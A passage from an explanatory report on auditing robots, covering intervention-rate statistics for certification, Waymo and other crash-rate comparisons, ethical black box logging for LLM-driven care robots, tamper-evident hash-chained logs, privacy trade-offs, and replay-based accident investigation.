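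The event and the exposure also have to match. In an example from Waymo, two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 per 100 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A company that counts every crash its own cars are in is measuring crashed vehicles per mile. If someone compares that rate with total crashes per mile, the company's cars look twice as dangerous as other cars when they are equally safe. The mistake is easy to make with national statistics. In 2022, American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

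Missing reports distort a rate just as badly. The study of Californian tests calculated one crash per 42,017 miles for self-driving cars and one per roughly 500,000 miles for conventional cars, a twelvefold difference. But California required the testing companies to report any damage, while ordinary drivers generally have to tell the police only about injuries or damage above about $1,000. About half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's summary of its research, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The institute's researchers read 736 later crash reports from self-driving companies and judged that an ordinary driver would have told the police about only 22% of them. If the same share held for the earlier tests, the twelvefold difference would shrink to less than threefold.

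In care homes, the same distortion can occur in the opposite direction, making robots appear to need less help than they do. If busy staff log only one in three interventions, a robot that needs 0.75 interventions per 100 hours appears to need 0.25.

### What 400 hours can show

Eide and Holt's certification proposal would allow more independence for a robot that works close to care-home residents without physically assisting them. The robot would first need at least 400 supervised hours on the task at that site, with no more than 0.25 interventions attributable to it per 100 hours, or one in 400 hours. Eide and Holt describe these numbers as proposals that nobody has validated with data.

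Suppose interventions occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, and one does not make another more or less likely. The number in T hours then follows the Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k events is

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\lambda T}(\lambda T)^k}{k!}$$

The probability of no events is e^(−λT). Setting this probability to 5% and solving for λ gives the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, which is about 3/T because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the 95% upper limit. If the true rate were higher, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time.

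With no interventions in 400 hours, the upper limit is 3/400 per hour, or 0.75 per 100 hours. So even a trial with no interventions can't rule out that the robot needs nearly three times as many as the proposal permits. The robot would have to run for about 1,200 hours without an intervention to support an upper limit of 0.25 per 100 hours. A robot that has one intervention in 400 hours also passes, though its upper limit is about 1.19 per 100 hours, almost five times the threshold.

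The same formula gives the chance that robots of different quality pass the test by having no more than one intervention.

| True interventions per 100 hours | Expected in 400 hours | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 (half the limit) | 0.5 | 91% |
| 0.25 (at the limit) | 1 | 74% |
| 0.5 (twice the limit) | 2 | 41% |
| 1.0 (four times the limit) | 4 | 9% |

A robot that needs interventions at twice the permitted rate passes about 41% of the time, while one exactly at the permitted rate fails 26% of the time. Because the proposal asks for *at least* 400 hours, a maker could also extend the test after a bad start. A robot with two interventions at 400 hours would meet the threshold at 800 if it had no more. With that one extension allowed, a robot at twice the permitted rate would pass 44% of the time instead of 41%.

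A longer trial separates good robots from bad ones much better. In a 4,000-hour trial that allows ten interventions, a robot that needs interventions at twice the permitted rate passes about 1% of the time, and one at half the rate passes 99% of the time. A robot exactly at the permitted rate fails 42% of the time. Changing the trial's length does little for that robot's chances, so its maker would do better to improve the robot.

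### When the rate changes

These calculations assume independent events, but interventions at a real site often come in runs. A low sun on a shiny floor, for example, may confuse the robot's cameras every few minutes for an afternoon. Suppose a robot has interventions at four times the permitted rate, always in runs of four, so that it averages one run per 400 hours. Its chance of finishing the trial without any interventions is 37%, compared with the 9% in the table. An auditor who sees several interventions with the same cause should report the number of both interventions and separate episodes.

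The assumption of a constant rate is less likely to hold. The rate can change when new residents arrive, furniture moves, or supervisors pay less attention after a quiet month. Software updates are the worst case, because the hours recorded before an update come from a version of the robot that is no longer in use. If a robot works eight hours a day and its maker updates it every 30 days, each version accumulates only 240 hours. Even with no interventions, 240 hours support an upper limit of only 1.25 interventions per 100 hours, which is five times the proposed threshold, and the count restarts with the next update.

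One solution is to pool hours from several robots. Five robots running the same version would reach 1,200 hours within the 30 days. This works only if their sites are similar, and Eide and Holt would not accept it as it stands because they tie the hours to one site. Another solution is to show that an update could not have affected the behaviour in question, which is plausible for a new battery display but much less so for a new language model. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company repeats its readiness analysis before releasing software updates that affect safety, then uses crash data to check its predictions.

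### Waymo's crash rates

Automated vehicles have better outcome data than any other robot. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, has required operators to report crashes of these vehicles since 2021. It does not require them to report mileage, but Waymo publishes the miles its cars drive without a human driver, so outsiders can calculate the cars' crash rate.

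The latest peer-reviewed comparison by crash type is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. Its human benchmarks use police crash records and state mileage data, limited to the vehicle types, road types and places that matched Waymo's service. Waymo had significantly lower rates than the benchmarks for crashes with any reported injury, crashes in which an airbag went off, and crashes with a suspected serious injury. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work that vehicle-to-vehicle crashes at intersections fell the most. It also reports that an earlier Waymo study, at 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes.

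Waymo has since extended the count to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the human benchmark of 3.77. For serious injuries or deaths, the rate is 0.01 per million miles, 95% below the benchmark of 0.21. Peer reviewers have approved the method, though not necessarily these newer totals.

Rare harms take a lot of driving to measure. The human rate of serious-injury crashes is 0.21 per million miles, so by the 3/T rule a fleet would have to drive about 14 million miles without one to show that its rate is lower. In its 2020 paper, Waymo had only 6.1 million miles, driven with trained operators on board, and claimed enough data to detect moderate or large differences only in the two milder classes.

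*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the IIHS study behind the 22% figure, is an independent check released in July 2026 and still a preprint. The researchers merged duplicates among 1,692 reports to the regulator from 2021 to 2024, which left 977 incidents. They dropped the quarter that happened off public roads, happened under manual driving or were not really crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car. For each remaining incident, they read the description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no company name or expensive sensors. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled the other cases by discussion.

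Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same areas. Allowing for chance in a count of 64, the reduction could be from about 59% to 75%. That range doesn't account for the researchers' judgments about which crashes to include. The cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often but were rear-ended only 40% less often, which makes sense since Waymo controls only one of the two drivers.

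This study's analysis is independent, but Waymo supplied the mileage and quotes IIHS's chief research officer on its website under a heading for its research partners. Teoh and colleagues say that reading every description by hand will not be sustainable as fleets grow.

### Are the comparisons fair?

Several choices in the method affect the size of the reduction. For example, Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to account for the 32% of injury crashes that it says are never reported to police. Without that correction, its 82% reduction would be about 74%. The company says a correction based on national data may not suit each city and acknowledges that no comparison is perfect. It gives two figures for the share of property-damage-only crashes that go unreported, 60% and 69.7%, and cites the same federal study for both.

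Location matters more. In San Francisco, IIHS found a 35% reduction in crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two figures cover different kinds of crash, and IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes across all cities. But the studies also compare Waymo's cars with different human drivers. IIHS used data for the whole urban area, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and dense districts generally have more crashes. IIHS's benchmark probably makes Waymo's cars look safer than they are in some cities and less safe in others. In Austin, IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 4% more crashes than human drivers, though the sample was small.

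Gizmodo's *Maybe We Should Pump the Brakes* objects that much of the research has Waymo employees among its authors, and that the cars had easier conditions than most drivers, with no approval for freeways around San Francisco until November 2025. The objection about authorship is fair, though Waymo publishes the data for others to reanalyse. The objection about freeways is weaker, because both Kusano and colleagues and Teoh and colleagues left freeways out of the human data too. Time of day is harder to account for, because the mileage data are annual averages. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, a study of 127 million Waymo miles, found that human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. on weekends were 2.67 to 6.23 times the overall average. Waymo's rates of injury and airbag crashes were still lower than the human rates at every time the study examined.

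The main disagreement is about which human drivers to compare robotaxis with. Waymo compares its cars with all drivers on the road, including drunk drivers and people in old cars, because it wants to know how its service changes the present situation. *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*, by the New York campaign group Open Plans, argues that robotaxis would replace professional drivers, who it says are 14 times safer than the city's average driver. The group's report with Hunter College, *How For Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC*, found that Waymo had fewer injury crashes than New York's taxis and ride-hail cars but more crashes with a serious injury or death. The rate of these serious crashes was 1.5 times as high, according to Gothamist's *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers*.

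Professional drivers are a sensible benchmark for a taxi service, but the 1.5 figure is weak. Waymo's published percentages imply only about three serious crashes in its 271 million miles, so the true rate could be anything from a fifth of the observed rate to almost three times it. The figure also compares Waymo's driving in other cities with taxis in New York. Miller (2026), who writes a newsletter on transport, rejects the finding outright. One of the report's authors told Gothamist that Waymo's safety claims are weakly supported because its cars "just haven't driven enough". That is a reasonable concern for deaths and serious injuries, but it applies equally to her own report.

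Waymo's safety record doesn't show that other companies' robots are safe. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless cars with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. Waymo's cars had a lower crash rate than the human drivers, while those of its rival Cruise, doing the same kind of work in the same city, had a significantly higher one.

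### Surgical robots, service robots and humanoids

Surgical robots have the longest record of outcomes in medicine. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) reviewed 10,624 reports that the US Food and Drug Administration received between 2000 and 2013. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions, such as burnt or broken pieces of instruments falling into the patient. Injuries and deaths together averaged about 83 per 100,000 operations. A surgeon steers these machines by hand, so little can be inferred from the figures about robots that a language model directs. The robot did not necessarily cause every reported death, and hospitals may leave many events unreported.

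The study is still a good model for auditors because it reports rates per operation and separates operations by type. Injuries, deaths and switches to conventional surgery were about twice as common per operation in heart, chest, head and neck surgery as in gynaecology and urology, where surgeons use robots most. A single average would make a hospital that takes on difficult operations look careless. Similarly, a robot that helps people out of bed will have more incidents than one that carries laundry.

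For humanoids and service robots, no comparable rates appear to be public. Individual accident records exist, and Du and Chen used public ones to build a set of test cases for their system. Such records help to show how accidents happen, but they don't give the hours that the robots worked. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* had no mileage for most companies, so it compared the mix of crash types between driverless and human-driven cars. An auditor could likewise compare two robots and find that dropped objects make up a much larger share of one's incidents than of the other's. This can show where to look for a fault, but it doesn't show how often incidents happen, because a robot with fewer incidents of every kind could have the same mix.

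Robot makers tend to publish how much their robots have been used, without the number of harmful events needed to calculate a rate. Diligent Robotics, for example, reports 1.25 million hospital deliveries by its Moxi robot, but the figure comes without a count of injuries, near misses or interventions. If the company could show that nobody had suffered a serious injury during those deliveries, the 3/T rule would put the serious injury rate below 2.4 per million deliveries. Hospitals could then compare that limit with the injury rate for porters doing the same work, if they record one.

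## The record an audit needs

An auditor who arrives a week after the wrong-cup incident can judge only what is still on record. The nurse remembers that the robot brought the wrong drink, but she can't know what input the planner received or whether it considered checking the label. In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues imagine an elderly woman who collapses at home and whose care robot fails to call for help. They write that her family would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill to learn what went wrong, and that the manufacturer might not be able to find out.

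The auditor needs an audit trail, a time-ordered record that lets an outsider reconstruct what the robot did and on what basis.

### The ethical black box

Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that robots carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and relevant information about the robot's internal state. They called it "ethical" because they thought it would be irresponsible to put robots among people without one. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017), which Winfield co-wrote, still listed what to record, how often, for how long and how to protect privacy as research questions.

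Winfield described an early version in Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021). He wrote it for the e-puck, a small robot with two motors. It stored the motor values, eight infrared readings, the battery level and a number for the robot's current decision, such as 2 for "turn left". *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) then set out a draft open standard for social robots, which are designed to interact with people.

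The draft has three types of record. A single "meta data" record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person with contact details. A single "data data" record gives the number of stored records and the dates of the oldest and newest. The rest are "robot data" records. These can hold motor commands and the positions the motors reached, sensor readings, camera stills, sound clips, text commands and replies, and a code for each decision with an optional reason. Every entry is a four-character label followed by a value, so "decC 0020:obstacle detected" means the robot took decision number 20 because it detected an obstacle. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't interfere with the robot.

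The recorder stores commands from users as they occur. By default, it stores motor and short-range sensor values every two seconds and a camera image every ten seconds or less often. These intervals may suit a small wheeled robot, but an arm moving at half a metre per second travels a metre between two records. A care robot could pick up a cup and turn away between two camera images, leaving no image of the label.

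The draft sets no period for keeping records. The recorder holds a fixed number of them and overwrites the oldest when it is full, so how long the data last depends on the storage and the size of the images. In the draft's example, an image is 307,200 bytes, and the prescribed text format doubles that. One such image every ten seconds comes to 5.3 GB a day, which would fill a 64 GB memory card in 12 days. The draft also has no rule for locking the records after an accident, so a robot that is put straight back into use may overwrite the evidence.

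Aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958. According to Winfield and colleagues, modern ones store more than 1,000 values, including control movements and autopilot settings. Cars have a simpler equivalent, the event data recorder, which has had a technical standard since 2004. The main difference is that the ethical black box is meant to store the machine's own decisions, ideally with reasons. Aircraft recorders are standard equipment, but the standard for the ethical black box is still a draft request for comments that leaves out the hardware. Nearly all of its robot data fields are optional, so a record could comply with only its own size, the date, the time and a checksum (a short number that reveals accidental damage to the data). Winfield calls the draft incomplete in Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022).

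### What a language model adds

The draft can store an instruction and a reply, but it has no fields for most of what determines a language model's answer. Makers may add their own fields, but if each chooses different ones, an auditor loses the benefit of a common format. The draft also allows only one meta data record, which is the only place for the robot's version number, so after a software update, earlier records would appear to come from the new version.

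An LLM-driven robot's log should include the exact instruction, the system prompt (the standing text that the maker or deployer puts before every request), the version of each model and piece of software, and the images that the planner received. It should also include any retrieved memory, meaning stored notes that the robot's software looks up and adds to the request.

The record should also include the sampling settings. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and usually draws one at random. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens, and the seed is the number that starts the random draw. The remaining entries are the plans the model proposed (including those it rejected), the commands sent to the motors, safety stops, and any times a person took over.

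An invented log of the wrong-cup case might look like this. The resident, Mrs Ellis, needs thickened drinks because of her swallowing disorder.

| Time | Field | Entry | Question nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:02:10 | Instruction | Care worker, by voice: "Bring Mrs Ellis her drink" | Did the care worker name the right resident? |
| 15:02:10 | System prompt | Version 17, with no rule about labels | Had anyone told the robot to check labels? |
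| 15:02:10 | Software | Planner 4.1, arm model 2.0 | Which other robots might have the same fault? |
| 15:02:11 | Retrieved memory | Care plan: "thickened drinks only" | Did the planner receive her care plan? |
| 15:02:11 | Image | Two cups on a trolley, one label visible | Could the planner have read the label? |
| 15:02:11 | Sampling | Temperature 0.7, seed 5521 | Is this choice typical of the model? |
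| 15:02:13 | Rejected plan | Read both labels, then fetch | Did the robot consider checking? |
| 15:02:13 | Chosen plan | Fetch the nearer cup | Did the planner or the arm choose the wrong cup? |
| 15:02:19 | Command | Close gripper on left cup | Did the arm software carry out the plan? |
| 15:02:48 | Command | Open gripper over table | When did the drink come within her reach? |
| 15:02:48 | Safety stop | Working, not triggered | Was the safety stop working? |
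| 15:03:01 | Takeover | Nurse pressed the stop button | Who was in control when the cup reached the table? |

Some of these gaps would change who is held responsible for the incident. If the record omits the retrieved memory, the care home can claim that it entered the care plan correctly, the maker can claim that the care plan never reached the robot, and the auditor can't decide between them. If the record includes that memory, the auditor can see that the planner had the care plan and chose a cup without checking its contents. If the record omits the rejected plan, the auditor can't tell whether the planner passed over a safer plan or never produced one.

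The image has to be the one the planner received, because a picture from the same camera three seconds later might show a label that was hidden when the planner chose its action. For the same reason, the clocks of the robot, the recorder and any remote server have to agree. Under the draft standard, the record includes both the robot's time and the recorder's time in case they differ.

If the log records the sampling settings and everything else that went into the request, an auditor can send the same request to the same model 200 times with different seeds. Skipping the label in 190 runs would show that the fault is part of the model's normal behaviour, while skipping it in two would suggest that the fault is rare, though a 1% error rate would still mean about 20 wrong choices in 2,000 similar deliveries. The log also has to include the model's original answer, because the auditor may not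 be able to reproduce it. Servers can differ slightly in their calculations, so repeating the original seed does not always give the same answer, and the supplier may have withdrawn the model by the time of the audit.

The record also needs an entry when the safety stop is not triggered, because a blank could mean either that nothing happened or that the recorder had lost contact with the stop.

Some robots can't supply every entry in the record. A vision-language-action model that turns images directly into movement may never write down an alternative, so there is no rejected plan to store. When a planner does write a reason for its choice, the log records only the stated reason, which isn't necessarily what caused the choice.

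### How to detect changes to the log

The robot's maker or the care home may have a motive to edit the log after an incident. The draft standard's checksum offers no protection against this, because anyone who changes a record can calculate a new checksum. Better protection takes three steps.

The first is a hash chain. A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string, and in practice nobody can find different data that produce the same string. In the chain, each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

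$$h_0 = H(r), \qquad h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, m_i)$$

Here H is the hash function, r is a random starting value, m_i is the i-th log entry, and the two bars mean that one piece of data follows the other. If someone at the maker changes the seventh entry of the sample log to hide that the robot considered reading the labels, the seventh hash and every hash after it will no longer match.

The culprit can get around this by recalculating every hash from the seventh onwards. The second step, a digital signature, makes that harder. The recorder signs the latest hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. Care-home staff without the secret key can't produce a valid signature for an altered log. But the maker may well have the key, and could sign the new version.

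The third step is therefore to send the latest hash somewhere outside the maker's control, such as to a regulator, an insurer or a public register. If the maker later produces an altered log, its final hash won't match the outside copy. The recorder has to send hashes often. If it sends one every hour, the maker has up to an hour to rewrite recent entries unnoticed.

Together, the three steps show only that nobody has altered the log since the outside copy was made. The log could still be wrong or incomplete. If the robot's software misread the label on the cup as "Ellis", the log will preserve that mistake. A hash chain also can't protect an entry that the recorder never received. Consecutive numbers and a regular "still recording" entry can expose a period when the recorder was off, but not software that never passes on rejected plans. To detect that, an auditor has to compare the log with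 an independent source, such as a corridor camera, or stage a delivery and check whether the log matches what happened.

### Three systems that researchers have built

Fernández-Becerra, González-Santamarta and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Trust in Autonomous Agents*, built a recorder with all three steps for robots that use ROS 2. This is the current version of the Robot Operating System, a widely used set of software tools in which a robot's programs exchange messages. The recorder saves 15 kinds of message, including the map, the planned path, speed commands, laser readings and camera images. It links their hashes in a chain, signs them in batches and sends them to Ethereum, a public blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger copied across many computers, and changing an old entry would mean changing everything after it on those copies too. The messages themselves stay off the ledger, but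 anyone can check whether a particular hash is on it and when it arrived.

To save computing time and fees, the recorder hashes only every n-th message of each kind, at an interval the operator chooses for that kind. If the interval for camera images is ten, someone could replace nine in ten images without breaking the chain. An auditor should therefore ask for the intervals first, and an LLM-driven robot should hash every instruction and plan, because these are few and small.

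Fernández-Becerra and colleagues tested the system in three navigation scenarios and report little effect on the robot's performance, even at high data rates. This suggests that tamper-evident logging is practical on a moving robot. However, the robot navigated with conventional software, and the system's language model only writes explanations of the log afterwards. None of the 15 kinds of message is designed for prompts or a language model's rejected plans.

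*Open, Reproducible and Trustworthy Robot-Based Experiments with Virtual Labs* (Alt, Picklum and colleagues, 2025) describes RobAuditor, which focuses on what the record means. RobAuditor comes from TraceBot, a project on robots that do laboratory work such as sterility testing for medicines. The robot's vision software logs which methods it tried on an object and its confidence in the results. A simulation of the laboratory predicts the result of each action, which the system compares with what the cameras record afterwards. RobAuditor turns these traces into a structured account of the task. When someone asks whether a step succeeded, it assembles small checking programs that each return a yes or no, a confidence level, an explanation and, if needed, a recovery plan, and then generates an audit trail from the results.

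This could save an auditor days of reading sensor data. But RobAuditor isn't independent, because it relies on the robot's own perception and on knowledge that its developers supplied. If the vision software mistakes one cup for another, the check can repeat the mistake. The storage system identifies each trace by its hash, so an auditor can detect later changes. Alt and colleagues give no error rates for the design and refer to a separate paper for an evaluation on sterility testing. A laboratory with a written protocol is also easier to check than a care home, where many important details, such as whose cup is whose, may not be in any protocol.

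TRACE has the most explicit measures of whether a record is good enough. Temel (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, designed it to store, for every decision, the objects the robot detected, the sensor readings behind them, what the robot inferred, the action it chose and the alternatives. In one example, a worker is 1.5 metres away and the robot stops. The log records the estimated collision risk of 0.70 as the reason, and that the robot would have slowed down instead if the worker had been at least two metres away.

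Temel tested TRACE on 500 decisions in a simulated warehouse and reports that the log linked 98.6% of the factors in those decisions to a sensor reading (evidence traceability). The log had no gaps for 99.0% of the time (temporal continuity), and it contained the action, the alternatives and the reason for 98.1% of the decisions (decision reconstructability). The extra work took about 0.12 milliseconds per decision, which is negligible for a robot that makes ten decisions a second.

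These scores are weak evidence about real robots. Temel chose how often the simulated recorder would fail, for example by cutting off 2% of the reasons, so the results largely reflect those choices. Temel also reports that 23 of the 500 decisions were not fully reconstructable, which would make the score 95.4% instead of 98.1%. Temel did not run the rival explanation methods, so their much lower scores are estimates. Temel acknowledges that the study involved no physical robot or human investigator.

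Reconstructability measures only whether the three items are present. If the robot had logged "chose the left cup, not the right one, because the left one belongs to Mrs Ellis", the decision would count as fully reconstructable even though the reason was false. The scores are still useful for finding missing data, which an auditor should do before reading the log for its content.

TRACE also depends on the robot's other software to supply the alternatives. Temel expects this to be easy because most robot software already keeps such information for debugging. That is plausible for a conventional planner that ranks several paths, or for a language model told to write out several plans, but much less so for a vision-language-action model.

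### The cost of keeping everything

Temel estimates that full records take 2 to 5 KB per decision, or 1.7 to 4.2 GB per robot per day at ten decisions a second. An ordinary hard drive could hold months of one robot's records. A fleet of 100,000 robots would need more than 30 petabytes (30 million GB) to keep records for six months, the period Temel takes from EU law. Temel projects that compression could reduce this to between 2 and 5 petabytes, but hasn't tested it at that scale.

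The proposed solution is to store records in tiers. The system keeps full detail for 24 hours, then keeps it only for decisions flagged as unusual and summarises the rest. This works for a collision, which everyone notices, but works badly for harm that comes to light later. Suppose the nurse had not been in the room, and Mrs Ellis had inhaled some of the drink and developed a chest infection three days later. The robot had completed the task without a safety stop, so nothing in its own data would have flagged the delivery, and the image of the cups would have been deleted by the time a doctor asked what she had drunk.

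For a care robot, recording by event is probably better. The recorder would save everything in the sample log whenever the robot received an instruction, made a plan or handed something over, and would keep little in between. If the robot that made 2,000 deliveries in 400 hours saved five images per delivery, at the size in the draft standard's example and without the doubling, they would take up about 3 GB. One image every ten seconds for the same 400 hours would take up about 44 GB and might still miss the moment when the planner chose the cup. However, recording by event shows little of what happens while the robot is idle, such as a resident tripping over it in a corridor. The recorder could cover many of those cases by continually overwriting a short buffer and saving it after a bump or a stop.

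### Recording people at home

Data that help an auditor can also expose the people around the robot. Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues (2020) planned a mock accident in a studio flat, with an actor as an 85-year-old resident, to find out what investigators would need (*What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*). They expected the recorder to hold the robot's video, audio of its conversations, its internal state, including its beliefs about the user, and data from home sensors on where she was and how she was doing. In a real home, this would be a detailed record of someone's health and habits. It would also include visitors and staff who never agreed to be recorded, and some residents with dementia may be unable to give meaningful consent.

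The draft standard has fields for images and sound but no rules on encryption, access or deletion. Developers have three main ways to limit the intrusion on privacy, and each weakens the audit.

One way to protect privacy is to record selectively. Recording by event already removes most of the footage. The recorder can also blur faces, delete sound once the software has turned speech into text, or stay off in bathrooms. But speech recognition makes mistakes, and if the sound is gone, nobody can check whether the care worker said "Ellis" or "Alice". Keeping only the sound of instructions to the robot is a reasonable compromise. A ban on recording in bathrooms is harder to reconcile with an audit, because falls happen there too. The robot could still log its position, commands and contact forces there without images.

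Encryption scrambles the stored data so that only someone with the key can read them. This protects residents if a thief takes the robot or breaks into the server, but not from whoever holds the key. If only the maker holds it, the auditor again relies on the maker's goodwill. The system can instead split the key so that, for example, the care home and an outside body must both agree before anyone opens a recording.

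Controlled access means setting limits on who may see which records, for what purpose and for how long. An auditor who wants to know how often the robot skips labels needs the plans and commands, but not the residents' faces. The system should also log each time someone opens a recording, so that the residents or their families can find out who has viewed it.

Privacy can also conflict with tamper evidence. If a resident asks the care home to delete a video, removing it from a hash chain looks like tampering. The recorder can avoid this by storing the video separately and putting only its hash in the chain. The care home can then delete the video, and the chain will still pass the check and show that a recording once existed.

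Hashes on a public ledger are permanent, and they can sometimes reveal what an entry says. An outsider who suspects that a short entry reads "thickened drinks only" can hash that phrase and see whether the result matches, though nobody can reconstruct a video from its hash. The random value at the start of Fernández-Becerra and colleagues' chain doesn't prevent this for later entries, because each later hash builds on the one before it, which the system publishes. Adding a secret random value to every entry would stop such guessing, and the care home could give those values to the auditor along with the log.

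## Finding out why the robot did it

Suppose the log of the wrong-cup case also contains a sentence that the planner wrote before it acted: "The nearer cup is Mrs Ellis's." An auditor who asks why the robot brought that cup may want to know what caused the robot to take it instead of the other. The auditor may instead want the reason the robot gave, which is the sentence in the log, or may want to know whether the action was justified, given the audit criteria and what the robot could have found out at the time.

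The answers can differ. The planner may tend to choose the closest cup, in which case the sentence about Mrs Ellis had no effect. An auditor who took the sentence as the cause would search the label-reading software for a fault and find none. If the closest cup had been hers, the delivery would have been correct but unjustified, because the robot never checked the label.

### Changing one thing at a time

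The auditor can use the log to rule out some causes before running any tests. In the sample log, the planner chose the nearer cup and the arm gripped the left one. If the camera image shows that the left cup was nearer, the arm followed the plan, so a faulty grasp can't explain the mistake. If the image is unclear, the auditor can set out two cups, repeat the command 50 times and count how often the arm takes the wrong one.

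The auditor can test the other causes by replaying the recorded request many times, then changing one element and replaying it again. These results are invented.

| Change to the request | Wrong cup, out of 200 runs | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 190 | The planner usually makes this mistake |
| Image shows both labels clearly | 184 | A hidden or misread label mattered little |
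| Memory entry removed | 189 | The memory entry didn't cause the mistake |
| Instruction says "the cup with her name on it" | 12 | The wording mattered |
| System prompt has a rule to read labels | 3 | The missing rule mattered |

The drop from 190 to 184 is too small to mean much, since two identical sets of 200 runs could easily differ by six.

Two of the changes prevent nearly all the mistakes, so the replay has identified two causes, but it can't show which of them somebody should have prevented. Most people would say that the care worker's instruction was clear enough for any colleague and that the robot should have had the rule. That is a judgment about justification, and it depends on the criteria.

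### When replay fails

Because the model samples its output at random, repeated runs give only the probability of a mistake. An exact replay is much harder to arrange. According to Du and Chen, it requires fixed copies of the model and its tools, and a server that runs the replays one at a time and does nothing else, because processing several requests together can change how numbers are rounded. A care home whose planner runs on a supplier's shared servers can't control this, so it has to rely on repeated runs.

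If the supplier has withdrawn the model, the auditor can test only its successor. If the successor chooses the right cup, the auditor still does not know why the original model chose the wrong one. A robot maker that uses a downloadable model can keep a copy of each version, but one that rents access needs a contract that requires the supplier to keep those copies.

An auditor can't always restore the scene. The saved image is enough to replay the planner's first choice, but if the planner chooses to read the labels in the replay, it needs a picture from another angle. Nobody took one, so the auditor has to rebuild the scene or simulate it. People are harder to restore than objects such as trolleys, because they may move while the robot works. If the robot had spent ten more seconds reading labels, the nurse might have left the room before it delivered the drink.

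### Investigating the surroundings too

Replay also can't explain why staff put two residents' cups on one trolley. In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield and colleagues propose a method that covers people and organisations as well as the robot. It follows the practice of industries such as aviation, where investigators ask what happened, why, and what to change so it doesn't happen again.

The investigators collect witness statements, the robot's records and physical evidence, and work out which facts they can rely on. They then draw a why-because graph, which starts with the accident and works back through the events that led to it. For each link, they ask whether the later event would have happened without the earlier one. The graph also includes things that should have happened but didn't.

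Winfield and colleagues apply the method to their invented case, in which an elderly woman called Rose fell from a chair while reaching into a cupboard. The robot didn't cause the fall, and its failure to call for help is a separate accident with its own graph. The robot kept losing its connection to the hub that linked it to the sensors in her home, disinfectant had damaged its own sensors, and Rose was too weak to call out to it from more than two metres away. She had forgotten her alarm bracelet, but it would not have helped because it used the same hub. The robot had asked aloud for help with the connection, but Rose probably didn't understand the problem.

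The main recommendations are a backup mobile connection and fault alerts that go to an engineer instead of the resident. Another is to tell the cleaner not to disinfect the robot, but this could create a new hazard, because the cleaner was doing it to control infection.

Winfield and colleagues stress that accident investigators usually work separately from anyone who assigns blame, so that witnesses feel free to speak openly. That separation is hard to keep in a formal audit, because the audit ends in a finding that someone must respond to. A care worker who expects to be disciplined may not admit that she put both cups on the trolley.

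### The exoskeleton exercise

The same research project staged mock accidents to test the method. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one from February 2024 that involved an exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps its wearer lift things. Volunteers improvised the roles in a mock warehouse. Paul, a worker wearing the exoskeleton, gets into a scuffle with his colleague Mike, and Mike falls. Paul then carries on without a supervisor, and a box falls on his face. The organisers cut the exoskeleton's power as part of the plot.

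Two investigators, who knew only the type of robot involved, arrived afterwards. They inspected the scene, interviewed the participants and then read the log, which was designed to store 12 values once a second. All the values went to zero at the time of Paul's accident, so the investigators concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power. They were much less sure about the scuffle. The log showed no arm movement, which suggested that Paul hadn't pushed Mike, but a fault that day had stopped the recorder from capturing the muscle-sensor data. A quick shove could also have fallen between two records.

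The investigators were right about the power, but a broken recorder could have produced the same zeros. Winfield and colleagues therefore recommend a regular "heartbeat" entry to tell the two apart.

The investigators said they should have read the log before the interviews so that they could ask more specific questions. They also warned that a log can be persuasive while recording only part of what happened. They found the sensor data hard to interpret without an exoskeleton expert, and wanted a tool that could plot the data or play it back.

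The exercise shows that the method can work, but it is weak evidence of how well. It had one team of investigators and no comparison team without a log, and the lead investigator, Carl Macrae, had co-written the original method. The exoskeleton also didn't use a language model. A language model's log would contain plans and reasons in plain words, which are easier to read than muscle signals but probably also easier to believe when they are wrong.

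### Explanations that a language model writes from the log

A language model can make logs easier to use by answering questions about them. The recorder that Fernández-Becerra and colleagues built does this. When someone asks a question, the software finds the most relevant passages in the log and gives them to Llama 2, an older model from Meta, which writes the answer.

The researchers tested it on three simulated journeys through a hospital. They asked 16 questions about each journey, six times each, and had GPT-4 compare the 288 answers with reference answers. They report that at least 75% of the answers were correct for each journey.

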